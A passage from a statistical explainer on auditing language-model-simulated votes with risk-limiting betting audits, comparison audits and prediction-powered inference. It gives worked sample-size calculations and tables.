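In a two-option vote without abstentions, the variance is close to ¼, and ln 20 is about 3. With 55 percent support, d is 0.05, so n is about 2 × 0.25 × 3 / 0.0025, or 600. The table gives the average sample for other margins at a 5 percent risk limit:

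| Real margin | Real support | d | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 60 percent | 0.10 | 150 |
| 10 points | 55 percent | 0.05 | 600 |
| 4 points | 52 percent | 0.02 | 3,750 |
| 2 points | 51 percent | 0.01 | 15,000 |

Halving the real margin, which the organisers don't know, quadruples the sample they need. If the simulation shows 55 percent support but real support is 51 percent, they need about 15,000 answers instead of 600. A stricter risk limit increases the sample much less. With 55 percent real support, the audit needs about 460 answers at a 10 percent limit and about 920 at 1 percent.

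The formula also works when some people abstain. Stark gives an example with 20,000 ballots, of which 10,000 are for the winner, 9,000 for the loser and 1,000 blank. The average score is 0.525 and the variance about 0.237, so the formula gives about 2,270 ballots. Stark's own figure is about 2,300.

A better bet won't reduce these numbers much if the gambler already knows the right share. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves a lower limit of the same form for every sequential test with this guarantee, as the risk limit becomes very strict. To do far fewer interviews, the auditor needs more information about each person, such as an accurate simulated vote to compare with the real one. If there are more than two options, the auditor runs one bet for each assertion, and the closest comparison usually determines the sample size.

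The numbers in the table are averages, and a single audit can take far longer, even when the reported share is exactly right. Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues calculated the spread for this case in *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020), using BRAVO with a 10-point margin and a 10 percent risk limit. The average is about 470 ballots, but half of all audits finish within 332. One in ten needs more than 974, and one in a hundred needs more than 2,155.

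### A fixed sample or a look after every answer

In a conventional test, the organisers choose the sample size in advance and look at the result once. With 600 votes, they can confirm the proposal at the 5 percent level if at least 321 are in favour. The betting test can stop at the 600th vote only if at least 330 are in favour, but it might have stopped much earlier.

If the organisers apply the conventional test repeatedly, the 5 percent guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the vote is really a tie, and they run the test after every 60 answers until they have 600. The chance of a significant result at one or more of these ten checks is about 17 percent. With 50 evenly spaced checks, it is more than a quarter. If they could keep asking people forever, they would be certain to get a significant result eventually.

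The mistake is common. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, in which 56 percent admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. They also describe a well-known study that reported benefits from "power posing". The researchers tested about 25 people, then 10 more, then 7, then 5, checking the effect as they went. The lead author later disavowed the conclusion, partly because of this repeated checking, which she recalled had seemed like a way to save money.

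A betting test can save money without this error. If real support is 55 percent and the organisers want a 90 percent chance of confirming it, the conventional test needs about 850 answers every time. BRAVO has about the same chance if the organisers allow up to 1,200 answers, and it uses about 550 on average. But if the vote is really a tie, BRAVO will almost always use all 1,200. A fixed sample is better when the organisers have to collect all the answers at once, as in a single mailing. They should choose between the two methods before seeing any answers.

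### Answers that arrive in batches

Survey organisers often send out a few hundred letters at a time, so the answers arrive in batches. The auditor should wait until a batch is complete and then read its answers in the order the organisers drew the names. If the most enthusiastic supporters reply first, reading the answers as they arrive could take the score to 20 even though the batch as a whole contains little evidence.

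Knowing the order of the draw can also save work. Zagórski and colleagues give an example with a reported share of 75 percent and a 10 percent risk limit, so the score has to reach a threshold of 10. The auditors draw 20 ballots at a time. The score reaches 10 at the 22nd ballot, but is below 10 after 40 and 60 ballots and above it after 80. Auditors who know the order can stop after the second batch, because the proof limits the chance that the score ever reaches the threshold. Auditors who know only the totals after each batch have to continue to 80 ballots.

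Zagórski and colleagues also developed tests for batches. The simplest, Minerva, uses the probability of drawing at least as many ballots for the reported winner as were observed. Suppose the reported share is again 75 percent, and 32 of the first 50 ballots are for the reported winner. Drawing exactly 32 is only 1.65 times as likely under the reported share as in a tie, so a BRAVO audit continues. But drawing 32 or more is about 30 times as likely, so a Minerva audit confirms the winner.

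Minerva would accept 31 of 50, a result that is more likely in a tie than with a 75 percent share. Athena, a stricter version, can rule out such results by also requiring the observed result to be at least as likely under the reported share as in a tie. In Iowa, where the 2016 presidential margin was 10.1 points, Athena needed a first batch of 753 ballots for a 90 percent chance of finishing at a 10 percent risk limit. BRAVO needed 1,024 if it used the order of the ballots and 1,520 if it did not. A postal survey using Athena could need several hundred fewer responses than one using BRAVO.

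### What an unconfirmed result means

If the score never reaches 20, the simulated outcome may still be right. Suppose the organisers stop at 1,200 answers, with 620 for the proposal and 580 against. The gambler has 0.13 units left, even though 51.7 percent of the sample is in favour. The 95 percent confidence interval for real support runs from about 49 to 54.5 percent, so the proposal could well pass. The score is low because the gambler bet on 55 percent support, and that bet loses money when 51.7 percent are in favour.

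If only 540 of the 1,200 people had been in favour, the proposal would probably have failed. But the gambler bet only on "for", so the audit couldn't have confirmed the failure. To be able to confirm either result, the organisers have to set up a second bet, on "against", beforehand. They can put half a unit on each side and confirm whichever side reaches 20 first. In this example, the half unit on "against" would have ended at about 200. Each half has to grow 40-fold instead of 20-fold, so the audit needs about 23 percent more answers on average. Waudby-Smith and colleagues combine bets in both directions for elections in which officials want to find the winner while keeping most votes secret.

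The organisers can also publish the strength of the evidence they did get. If the score peaked at 8, the measured risk is 1/8, or 12.5 percent, the strictest risk limit at which the audit would have confirmed the outcome. Like the risk limit, the measured risk is not the chance that the outcome is wrong.

Karov and Naor use a measure of this kind to check whether a census gives each region the right number of seats in parliament. Their audit uses the survey of randomly chosen households that many countries already run after a census, and it returns the risk limit at which it can approve the allocation of seats. Organisers who can afford only one sample could report their result in the same way.

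### Setting a maximum sample

The organisers will want to limit how many people they ask. This can't raise the chance of confirming a wrong outcome, because it only gives the gambler fewer opportunities to reach 20. The cost is a greater chance of failing to confirm a true winner. For BRAVO with a simulated share of 55 percent and a 5 percent risk limit, the approximate chances of confirming the proposal are:

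| Maximum number of answers | Real support 55 percent | Real support 52.5 percent | Exact tie | Average answers used at 55 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 64 percent | 22 percent | 3 percent | 430 |
| 900 | 81 percent | 31 percent | 4 percent | 510 |
| 1,200 | 90 percent | 38 percent | 4 percent | 550 |
| 2,500 | 99 percent | 54 percent | 5 percent | 600 |

If organisers budget for the average of 600 answers, the audit will fail to confirm a proposal with 55 percent support more than a third of the time. Doubling the maximum to 1,200 cuts this to one time in ten and adds only about 120 interviews on average, because most audits stop early. Organisers still need enough money for all 1,200.

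If they think real support may be closer to 52.5 percent, a higher maximum helps much less. They should probably plan to hold the real vote instead, or look for a method that needs fewer people.

If the maximum sample size is low, the chance of confirming a tie is below the 5 percent the organisers allowed, so they could accept a score slightly under 20. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) compared methods with maximum samples of 500 to 3,000 ballots and adjusted each threshold to bring the largest risk as close as possible to 5 percent. The adjustment only slightly improved the performance of methods that already guaranteed the limit. The organisers would have to calculate the lower threshold before the audit and could not raise the maximum afterwards.

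If the auditors keep the threshold at 20 and later find money for more interviews, they can continue the audit. The gambler must keep betting with the money left after the last answer, because starting again with a fresh unit would be a new audit.

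## Comparing each sampled voter with the vote simulated for them

A polling audit needs about 600 answers on average to confirm a proposal with 55 percent real support, and it uses only the total from the file of 200,000 simulated votes. In a comparison audit, the auditor also looks up the vote simulated for each person in the sample. A few dozen people are enough if nearly all the simulated votes are right, but if many are wrong, a comparison audit can need a larger sample than a polling audit.

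### From the share of votes to the size of the errors

Before sampling, the auditor needs a fixed reference value for each person on the register. Here it is the score of the person's simulated vote: 1 for a vote in favour of the proposal, 0 for a vote against it and ½ for an abstention. The overstatement is the reference value minus the score of the person's real vote. It is 1 if the simulated vote is in favour and the real vote is against, and −1, also called an understatement, if the votes are the other way round.

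Let x̄ be the average reference value on the register and Ā the average score of the real votes. The proposal passes if Ā is above one half. The average overstatement is x̄ − Ā, so the proposal passes exactly when

x̄ − Ā < x̄ − ½.

The organisers know the right-hand side before they ask anyone. With a simulated share of 55 percent, it is 0.05, so the auditor has to show that the average overstatement is below 0.05. If 200,000 simulated votes include 30,000 overstatements and 20,000 understatements, for example, the average is 10,000 / 200,000, or 0.05, and the real vote is a tie.

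### The score for one voter

To use the betting test, the auditor needs a score that can't be negative and that averages more than one half exactly when the proposal passes. Ek, Blom and colleagues (2026), in *Doing More With Less*, write it as

B = (u + A − x) / (2u − v).

A is the score of the person's real vote, x is their reference value, u is the highest score a vote can get, and v is the margin according to the reference values, 2x̄ − 1. In the example, u is 1 and v is 0.10, so B = (1 + A − x) / 1.9. The average of B is (0.45 + Ā) / 1.9, which is above one half exactly when Ā is above one half.

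With two options and abstentions, B has five possible values. The last column gives the factor by which each one multiplies the gambler's money if the gambler uses the bet 1 + 0.57 × (B − ½), which suits a simulation that gets about 15 percent of individual votes wrong:

| Simulated vote and real vote | Overstatement | B | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated for, really against | 1 | 0 | 0.715 |
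| Simulated for, really abstains; or simulated abstention, really against | ½ | 0.26 | 0.865 |
| Both the same | 0 | 0.53 | 1.015 |
| Simulated against, really abstains; or simulated abstention, really for | −½ | 0.79 | 1.165 |
| Simulated against, really for | −1 | 1.05 | 1.315 |

A match earns the gambler a little, whichever way the person votes. One full overstatement costs as much as about 22 matches earn.

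Suppose 400 people answer and nobody abstains. The simulated vote is right for 338 of them, 31 simulated supporters are really opponents (overstatements), and 31 simulated opponents are really supporters (understatements). The gambler has 22.7 units, enough to confirm the proposal at a 5 percent risk limit. In a polling audit of the same people, with 220 for and 180 against, the gambler would have 7.4 units. But if 36 of the errors were overstatements and 26 were understatements, the gambler in the comparison audit would have 1.1 units, too few to confirm the proposal.

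Comparing each voter with their simulated vote doesn't make refusals any less damaging. Under the strict rule, the overstatement is 1 for every simulated supporter who doesn't answer, and the organisers need the same high response rate as in a polling audit.

### Whose records the auditor may compare with

In an election, the reference values usually come from the scanner, which stores how it read each ballot. Stark showed that they can come from any source. The total overstatement, which is the sum of (x − A) over everyone on the register, equals the sum of all reference values minus the sum of all real scores. The real scores are the same whoever made the file, so two files whose reference values have the same total also have the same total overstatement, even if they disagree about most individuals. If an audit is valid with one file, it is valid with the other. Stark calls audits based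 on this result ONEAudit, where ONE stands for "overstatement-net-equivalent".

The file doesn't even have to reproduce the reported total. Spertus, Glazer and Stark (2025), in *Dice, but don't slice*, note that auditors can set the missing values arbitrarily as long as they do so before the audit and the average of all the values is above one half. That average then determines the allowed overstatement. A language model's votes meet these conditions, and so do its probabilities, votes guessed from last year's results, and 110,000 votes for and 90,000 against assigned at random. They all give the same protection against confirming a wrong outcome, but the auditor will need to sample far more people if the file matches their real votes poorly.

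The organisers have to finalise the simulated votes before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise, someone could correct only the votes simulated for the sampled people, and the auditor would find no overstatements.

If the organisers give everyone the same reference value, 0.55, the comparison audit becomes a polling audit. B is then 0.76 for every supporter and 0.24 for every opponent, so the auditor learns from it only how the person voted. Stark proves that the two kinds of audit are algebraically equivalent in this case.

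Nobody appears to have published a use of ONEAudit on simulated votes. Several simulation studies listed by Hullman and colleagues, including one on electoral college forecasts, relied on correlations and similar trends to show that simulated answers resembled human ones. The closest published method, from *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023), is for company accounts. It assumes that an AI system predicts how much of each transaction a company has misstated. Auditors check a random selection of transactions by hand and estimate the misstated share of the total value to a chosen precision. The method uses these checks to estimate how useful the predictions are, and gives the predictions no weight if they turn out to be unrelated to the real errors.

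*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes a method for evaluating language models that uses almost the same bet as a comparison audit. For each labelled prompt, the method adds the prediction error to the average prediction over all prompts. For a sampled voter this would be 0.55 + A − x, and betting that its average exceeds one half is the same as betting on B. The method can also draw some prompts more often than others, in which case it divides each error by the relative chance of drawing that prompt.

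*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) presents a test that also bets on predictions. The test stays valid when the predictions are inaccurate, but the proof relies on assumptions about how the distribution of the data can change. The comparison audit seems safer for a vote because it needs only a random draw and reference values fixed in advance.

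### Looking up the right record

In an ordinary comparison audit, the auditors pick a scanner record at random and then find the matching ballot. The organisers of a simulated vote start instead with a name on the register and then find that person's simulated vote. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, similarly propose starting from the ballot when ballots lie in a box in random order. They warn that if several ballots carry the same identification number, they all lead to one record, and other records may belong to no ballot. The auditors can never draw those records, so they can't discover that the records are false.

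The same could happen with a file of simulated votes. Suppose 10,000 of the 110,000 simulated supporters have register numbers that belong to nobody. Suppose also that 10,000 real people have no record, and the software matches each of them to someone else's vote against the proposal. Then 100,000 real people have a simulated vote for the proposal and 100,000 have one against. If all these votes are correct, the real vote is a tie, but the auditor finds no overstatements and confirms that the proposal passed.

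Fuller and colleagues had to add a statistical test for repeated numbers on paper ballots, and this test can require a larger sample. Simulated votes don't need it, because a computer can compare the whole file with the register in seconds. The organisers should check that each person has exactly one reference value and calculate the average from those values alone.

### How much accurate records save

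Stark calculated the savings for the contest of 20,000 ballots in which the winner leads by 10,000 votes to 9,000. Half the ballots arrived by mail and have individual scanner records. Voters cast the other half in ten precincts of 1,000 ballots each, where the officials have only totals. Stark gives every ballot in a precinct that precinct's average as its reference value. All the sample sizes are for a 5 percent risk limit and assume that the reported results are right:

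| Reference values | Ballots needed |
|---|---|
| None (polling audit) | about 2,300 |
| Accurate record for every ballot | about 125 |
| Precinct averages for half the ballots, precincts split 900 to 100 | about 800 |
| Precinct averages for half the ballots, precincts split 990 to 10 | about 170 |

Precinct averages work well as reference values when neighbours vote alike. In a precinct where 990 of 1,000 people voted for the winner, a reference value of 0.99 is off by only 0.01 for those 990. If each precinct had split evenly, a reference value of 0.5 would be off by 0.5 for every voter.

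The auditor can reduce these numbers further with better bets. In simulated elections, Spertus and colleagues cut the expected work of a ONEAudit by 70 to 85 percent compared with the existing software. For San Francisco's 2024 mayoral race, the sample fell from about 200 ballot cards to about 100.

### Why simulated votes save much less

Accurate records cut the sample from 2,300 ballots to 125 in Stark's example because the scanner almost never misreads a vote. *The Decisive Power of Indecision* (Fuller, Pai and Russell, 2024) cites estimates that records and ballots differ in up to 0.5 percent of cases. Language models get 15 to 20 percent of votes wrong even in a two-party election where they are given each person's party, and they may get about half wrong on a policy question.

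The sample size depends on the individual error rate through the variance. As in a polling audit, the approximate number of answers is 2σ² × ln(1/α) / d², where d is the amount by which the real average exceeds one half. In a comparison audit, the gambler in effect bets on the average of 0.05 + A − x. This average exceeds zero by the same d, but the variance is different. Without abstentions, A − x is 0 for a match and 1 or −1 for an error. If the errors are equally common in both directions, its variance is simply the individual error rate e, so

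n ≈ 2e × ln(1/α) / d².

With 55 percent real support and a 5 percent risk limit, the sample size n is about 2,400 × e, where e is the share of simulated votes that are wrong. The polling audit has a variance of about ¼ instead of e, so it needs about 600 answers. The two methods need the same number of answers when about 25 percent of the simulated votes are wrong.

The formula assumes small stakes, so it is too optimistic when errors are rare. At an error rate of 5 percent it gives 120 people, but a full calculation of the gambler's best bet gives about 155. The table uses the full calculation and assumes that the errors balance:

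| Individual votes wrong | People needed, real support 55 percent | People needed, real support 52.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 120 |
| 5 percent | 155 | 525 |
| 15.5 percent | 380 | 1,500 |
| 25 percent | 600 | 2,400 |
| 30 percent | 720 | 2,900 |
| 40 percent | 960 | 3,800 |
| 50 percent | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| No comparison (polling audit) | 600 | 2,400 |

If the model were wrong about 15.5 percent of voters, the error rate Majumdar and colleagues measured for American presidential votes, comparing each sampled voter with their simulated vote would reduce the number of interviews needed by a little over a third. For a policy question on which the model is wrong 40 percent of the time, the organisers would have to interview 360 more people than if they ignored the individual simulated votes.

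It may seem odd that the comparison stops helping at 25 percent, when a simulation that is right three times out of four clearly knows something about the voters. The reason is that subtracting the simulated vote has two effects. It removes the part of the variation that the model predicted correctly, but it also adds the model's own mistakes. In symbols,

variance of (A − x) = variance of A + variance of x − 2 × covariance of A and x.

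If the simulated and real votes have the same variance, subtracting the simulated vote from the real one reduces the variance only when their correlation is above one half. At a 25 percent error rate, the correlation is almost exactly one half. If the simulated votes are assigned at random, the correlation is zero, which doubles the variance and the sample size needed. The auditor can avoid this increase by giving the predictions less weight.

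The break-even also depends on how close the real vote is. In general it is s × (1 − s), where s is the real share of supporters. If 70 percent of voters support the proposal, comparing helps only when fewer than about 21 percent of the simulated votes are wrong. This seldom matters, because a small sample is enough to confirm a lead that large.

### Why a close vote is expensive again

Halving the margin quadruples the sample needed in a polling audit, but only doubles it in a comparison audit of an election, where, as Fuller, Harrison and Russell explain, the sample grows with the inverse of the margin. In the table above, the sample doubles in the first row, from 60 to 120 people, but roughly quadruples in the rows with error rates of 15.5 percent or more.

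When the records are perfect, the gambler can stake nearly everything on each answer. Each match multiplies the money by about 1 + d, so the gambler needs about ln(20) / d matches, or about 60 when d is 0.05. When errors are common, the same stake would soon lose the gambler nearly all the money. The best stake is then roughly proportional to d / e, and because each unit staked gains d on average, the gain per answer is proportional to d² / e.

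The change happens when the error rate is no longer small compared with d. Scanner error rates are usually well below that level, so election auditors benefit from the rule that requires a smaller sample. For simulated votes with an error rate of 15 percent to get the same benefit, d would have to be much larger than 0.15. The proposal would then need well over 65 percent of the vote, and a polling audit already requires only a small sample at that margin.

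### Improving the reference values

Organisers who want to compare individual votes should use the model's probabilities rather than its single choices, if the probabilities are well calibrated. Good calibration means, for example, that about 75 percent of the people given a 75 percent chance of supporting the proposal really do support it. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 60 percent of the voters a 75 percent chance and the rest a 25 percent chance. Real support is then about 55 percent.

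If the organisers assign everyone their more likely choice, the simulated share is 60 percent and a quarter of the individual votes are wrong, so the audit needs about 600 people. If they use the probabilities as reference values instead, it needs about 460. An assigned choice is off by either 0 or 1, whereas a probability of 75 percent is off by 0.25 three times out of four and by 0.75 otherwise. The average squared error is therefore 0.25 for the choices and about 0.19 for the probabilities.

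Fuller, Pai and Russell found a smaller benefit from having scanners record probabilities instead of firm readings for paper ballots with faint or stray marks. In a contest with a 1-point margin, this cut the sample size that would be enough in 95 percent of audits from 1,028 ballots to 920. Wrong probabilities could make the sample larger or smaller than firm readings would, depending on the direction of the error. For simulated votes, the organisers should test the calibration of the probabilities on people outside the audit.

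The organisers can also use different kinds of reference values for different voters. Suppose party is known for half the people on the register, and the model gets 15.5 percent of their votes wrong. For the other half, only age and address are known, and the model gets 45 percent wrong. If the organisers use the simulated votes for everyone, they need a sample of about 730 people. If they instead use a reference value of 0.55 for each person whose party is unknown, they need about 490.

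This works much like Stark's treatment of ballots without individual records. Spertus and colleagues simulated audits of 200,000 ballot cards with 55 percent support, where half the cards had accurate individual records and the other half had only an average of 0.55. With the best bet, the audits needed 309 cards on average, close to the 300 that the variance formula gives.

In their simulations of the same contest, a bet designed for nearly perfect records needed more than 110,000 cards on average, because it staked so much that ordinary errors ruined the gambler. Dividing the money equally among 100 different stakes took 373 cards. This approach therefore seems safest for simulated votes, whose error rate the organisers know only roughly.

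Drawing a separate sample from each group of voters is less promising. Spertus and colleagues found that it increased the work by about 25 percent on average, because when the totals are accurate, the average overstatement is zero in every group and separate samples have no advantage. Their study did not cover groups with different errors. Simulated votes can have such errors: Pew Research Center found that its digital twins were too favourable to Trump almost only among Republicans. Separate samples might help in that case.

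### Counting only the mismatches

Ek and colleagues study a simpler audit that counts mismatches between the records and the real votes, ignoring the direction of each error. They calculate how many records would have to be wrong for the outcome to be wrong. If the auditor can show that there are fewer mismatches than that, the outcome is right. The method is easy to explain, and it works for some voting rules that have no other efficient audit. In a four-seat contest in Glasgow with 8,869 ballots, for example, at least 161 records, or 1.8 percent, would have to be wrong. If there were no errors, the audit would need to sample about 168 ballots.

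Simulated votes contain far too many errors for this method. Each simulated supporter who is actually an opponent reduces the lead by two votes. In the example, the proposal leads by 20,000 votes, so 10,000 errors could produce a tie. The auditor can therefore confirm the proposal only if fewer than 5 percent of the simulated votes are wrong, which is half of the 10-point margin. Typical error rates are at least 15 percent.

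The simulated winner may still be correct. If the simulation counted 15,500 opponents as supporters and 15,500 supporters as opponents, the errors would cancel and the proposal would really get 55 percent, as simulated. But 15.5 percent of the votes would be mismatches, and no sample would confirm the outcome by counting them. At this error rate, counting mismatches would work only if the simulated margin exceeded 31 points.

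Even with a much more accurate simulation, counting mismatches would require a far larger sample than using the direction of the errors. If 4 percent of the simulated votes were wrong, counting mismatches would take about 2,700 people on average, because 4 percent is hard to distinguish from 5. An audit that uses the direction of the errors would take about 135. Ek and colleagues saw the same problem in their simulated election audits. When the errors cancelled and about as many records were wrong as it would take to change the outcome, counting mismatches typically led to a full hand count, while the ordinary comparison often finished after a small fraction of the ballots.

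The method also can't use probabilities, because they never exactly match a vote of 0 or 1, so every person would count as a mismatch. Ek and colleagues give a similar warning about combining the method with the averages that ONEAudit uses.

### Letting rival simulators compete

Fuller, Pai and Russell describe an audit in which each candidate may submit a full record of the ballots. If two records give different winners, they must differ on some ballots. The auditor draws and reads a few of these, and rejects a record if it is wrong about more than half of them. The number of ballots the auditor reads doesn't depend on the margin. With perfect records, reading a single ballot could settle a dispute between two candidates.

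With simulated votes, a group that opposes the proposal could hire another company to simulate the same voters, and the auditor would need to ask only the people whose simulated votes differ. However, the guarantee requires at least one record to name the true winner and have an error rate below a quarter of its own margin. If that margin is 10 points, fewer than 2.5 percent of the record's votes can be wrong.

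The limit follows from how many ballots the records disagree on. A record that reverses a 10-point margin must differ from the correct one on at least 5 percent of the ballots. If the better record is wrong about 2.5 percent of all ballots, those errors could make up half of the disagreements, and the better record could lose the comparison.

Errors that both simulators make can lead to a wrong result. Suppose simulator X predicts 110,000 votes for the proposal and simulator Y predicts 90,000. They disagree about 20,000 people, whom X counts as supporters and Y as opponents. In reality 12,000 of these people support the proposal, so X is right more often and will probably win the contest. The simulators agree about the other 180,000 people and predict an even split, but only 85,000 of them support the proposal. The proposal would get 97,000 of the 200,000 votes and fail. The auditor would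 never ask anyone from the group of 180,000, because the simulators agree about them. Language models trained on much the same text could well share such errors.

Rival simulations are more useful as alternative sets of reference values. Before the draw, the auditor puts half a unit of money on a bet that uses X's file and half on one that uses Y's, provided the reference values in each file average more than one half. Both bets use the same random sample, and the auditor confirms the proposal when their combined value reaches 20. The risk limit holds even if both files are poor. If one file is much better than the other, the audit needs at most about 23 percent more people than if the organisers had known which to use. If Y's file predicts that the proposal will fail, as in the example above, the auditor can put Y's half on a plain polling bet instead, which limits how many extra people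 are needed if X's simulation is worse than expected.

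## Combining real and simulated votes into one estimate

An audit can only confirm the simulated outcome or leave it unconfirmed. If the simulation gives a proposal 55 percent and its real support is 49 percent, the audit will most likely collect hundreds of real votes without confirming the outcome. The organisers can instead use those votes to correct the simulated share, as survey researchers do, and report the result with a margin of error. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It works even if the simulated winner is wrong, because it replaces the simulated result instead of checking it.

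### From 55 percent to 49

Suppose the organisers simulate all 200,000 votes and get 55 percent for the proposal. They then ask 400 people picked at random from the register whether they support it, and everyone answers. The model predicted that 224 of these people (56 percent) would support the proposal, but only 200 (50 percent) do. The simulation is 6 points too high in the sample, so the organisers subtract 6 points from the simulated 55 percent and report 49 percent.

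They could have ignored the simulation and reported 50 percent. The corrected figure is a point lower because the sample contains slightly too many predicted supporters, 56 percent compared with 55 percent on the register. If the predictions correlate with the real votes, the sample probably contains slightly too many real supporters as well.

In symbols, the estimate is

x̄ + (1/n) × Σ(A − x),

where x̄ is the average simulated vote on the register, and the sum runs over the n people in the sample, each with a real vote A and a simulated vote x. The second term is the average overstatement from the comparison audit with its sign reversed.

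Bias in the simulation cancels because it enters the formula twice with opposite signs. If a different model gave everyone a 10-point higher chance of supporting the proposal, the first term would rise by 10 points and the second would fall by 10. More generally, the second term averages Ā − x̄ over all the random samples the organisers might have drawn, where Ā is the real share of supporters on the register. Adding the first term, x̄, gives an estimate that averages Ā.

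Errors that differ from person to person also cancel on average, but they make the estimate less precise. In the example, 42 simulated supporters really oppose the proposal and 18 simulated opponents really support it. The variance of A − x is about 0.146, so the standard error is √(0.146 / 400), or 1.9 points. The 95 percent interval runs from about 45 to 53 percent, compared with 45 to 55 using the real votes alone. The organisers have good reason to doubt the simulated 55 percent, but they don't know whether the proposal would pass.

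### The same formula in survey sampling

Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the method's formula is identical to one that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976, before it was called PPI. Survey statisticians used it with predictions made from census or administrative records, usually by regression.

The older theory also fits a vote better. The literature on prediction-powered inference usually treats both the people who answered and the people with only a prediction as samples from an imaginary infinite population. Survey statisticians treat the population as a fixed list, so the only chance involved is in who gets asked. On a register where everyone has a simulated vote, x̄ is a known number with no sampling error. The variance of the estimate is then

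(1 − n/N) × S² / n,

where N is the size of the register and S² is the variance of A − x. With 400 people out of 200,000, the first factor hardly matters. In a club that asks 150 of its 300 members it is one half, which cuts the margin of error by about 30 percent.

### Giving the simulation less weight

Subtracting the simulated votes adds more noise than it removes when more than about a quarter of them are wrong, as in the untuned comparison audit. The remedy is a tuning weight, λ, which Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added to prediction-powered inference. The estimate becomes

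real share in the sample + λ × (simulated share on the register − simulated share in the sample).

In the example, the estimate is 50 + λ × (55 − 56). A weight of λ = 1 gives the earlier 49 percent, and a weight of 0 leaves out the simulation and gives 50 percent. Any weight fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate, because the two simulated shares are equal on average.

The weight does affect the precision. The variance of the estimate is

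(variance of A − 2λ × covariance of A and x + λ² × variance of x) / n,

and it is smallest when λ is the covariance divided by the variance of x. At that weight, it equals the variance of an ordinary poll multiplied by 1 − R², where R² is the squared correlation between real and simulated votes. R² can't be negative, so with the best weight a poor simulation can't widen the interval. If the simulated votes are unrelated to the real ones, the best weight is zero and the organisers are left with an ordinary poll. If 40 percent of the simulated votes are wrong, full weight would make the interval about 27 percent wider than the poll's, whereas the best weight makes it about 2 percent narrower.

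The effective sample size is the number of real answers that would give the same precision without any predictions:

effective sample size = n / (1 − R²).

At an individual error rate of 15.5 percent, the correlation between simulated and real votes is about 0.69 and R² is about 0.47, so 400 real answers combined with the simulated votes give the same precision as about 760 real answers alone. At 30 percent, R² is only about 0.16, and 400 answers are worth about 470. The gain is small because a model with that error rate is right 70 percent of the time, while random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

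The organisers can use the same weight to confirm an outcome with fewer people. Since the reference values don't have to be the simulated votes themselves, the organisers can move each one towards the average before the draw. With a weight of 0.7, a simulated supporter gets 0.865 instead of 1 and a simulated opponent gets 0.165 instead of 0, and the average is still 0.55. For real support of 55 percent and a 5 percent risk limit, the audit then needs about 600 × (1 − R²) people:

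| Individual votes wrong | Best weight | People needed at full weight | People needed at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 percent | 0.7 | 380 | 310 |
| 25 percent | 0.5 | 600 | 450 |
| 30 percent | 0.4 | 720 | 500 |
| 40 percent | 0.2 | 960 | 570 |
| 50 percent | 0 | 1,200 | 600 |

### Choosing the weight without losing the guarantee

The organisers don't know the best weight, and the obvious way to estimate it uses the same real votes they need for the correction. Angelopoulos and colleagues state that their tuned intervals always improve on those from real answers alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds only as the sample becomes large.

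Using the same answers to choose the weight and to make the estimate biases the estimate slightly. It also means that the usual standard error formula always gives a smaller figure than for an ordinary poll, even if the true error is larger. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein data with predictions that had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values. With 20 labelled examples, the intervals contained the true average only 87 percent of the time.

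Cross-fitting removes the bias. The organisers split the real votes at random into two halves, use each half to choose the weight for the other, and average the two estimates. They can also fix the weight before anyone answers, using an error rate from an earlier test. If they expect 15 percent of the simulated votes to be wrong, a weight of 0.7 is about right. A bad guess at the error rate makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In a sequential audit, the auditor can update both the weight and the stake before each answer, using the answers already received.

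Estimating the weight adds some error, so using a very weak simulation makes the estimate slightly less precise. For data that follow a bell curve, a cross-fitted estimate from n answers is more precise than an ordinary poll only if the correlation is above 1/√(n/2 − 2), which is 0.07 with 400 answers and 0.21 with 50. As a rule of thumb for votes, these thresholds correspond to getting about 46 and 39 percent of individual votes wrong. If the simulation is worthless, cross-fitting increases the variance by only about 0.5 percent with 400 answers, but by 11 percent with 20.

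### How much researchers have gained

The largest test of the method on survey questions found modest gains. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, took 37 opinion questions and 46 health questions from two American surveys. They predicted the answers from facts such as age, education and income, which a census file of more than three million people also records. They compared language models with supervised predictors, which are statistical models trained on real answers. The table gives the average increase in effective sample size:

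| Source of the predictions | Opinion questions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, trained on earlier years of the survey | 7.5 percent | 12.2 percent |
| Supervised, trained on the same year | 6.5 percent | 9.8 percent |
| Best language model | 2.8 percent | 2.6 percent |

At the language model's rate for opinion questions, combining 400 real answers with simulated ones gives an estimate about as precise as 411 real answers alone. Running 200,000 simulations to save 11 interviews would make little sense. But the profiles did not include party, which predicts many political choices well. If the organisers know each voter's party and the model gets 15.5 percent of the votes wrong, adding the simulations is like increasing the number of real answers by nearly 90 percent.

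Language models are more useful when a question is new, because a supervised predictor needs earlier answers to train on. For people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated at 0.44 with the real answers. A supervised predictor reached 0.33 after training on 100 answers and 0.46 after 1,000. Organisers who put a new proposal to a vote will rarely have 1,000 earlier answers to it. However, opinions on a proposal may be harder to predict than health.

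*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tests four ways of simulating answers to one question about diet and two about opinions. It reports that simulation alone had an average bias of 24 to 86 percent of the true average. The 24 percent comes from a baseline without a language model, which used people's answers from the previous day or random answers. The language-model methods had biases of 35 to 86 percent.

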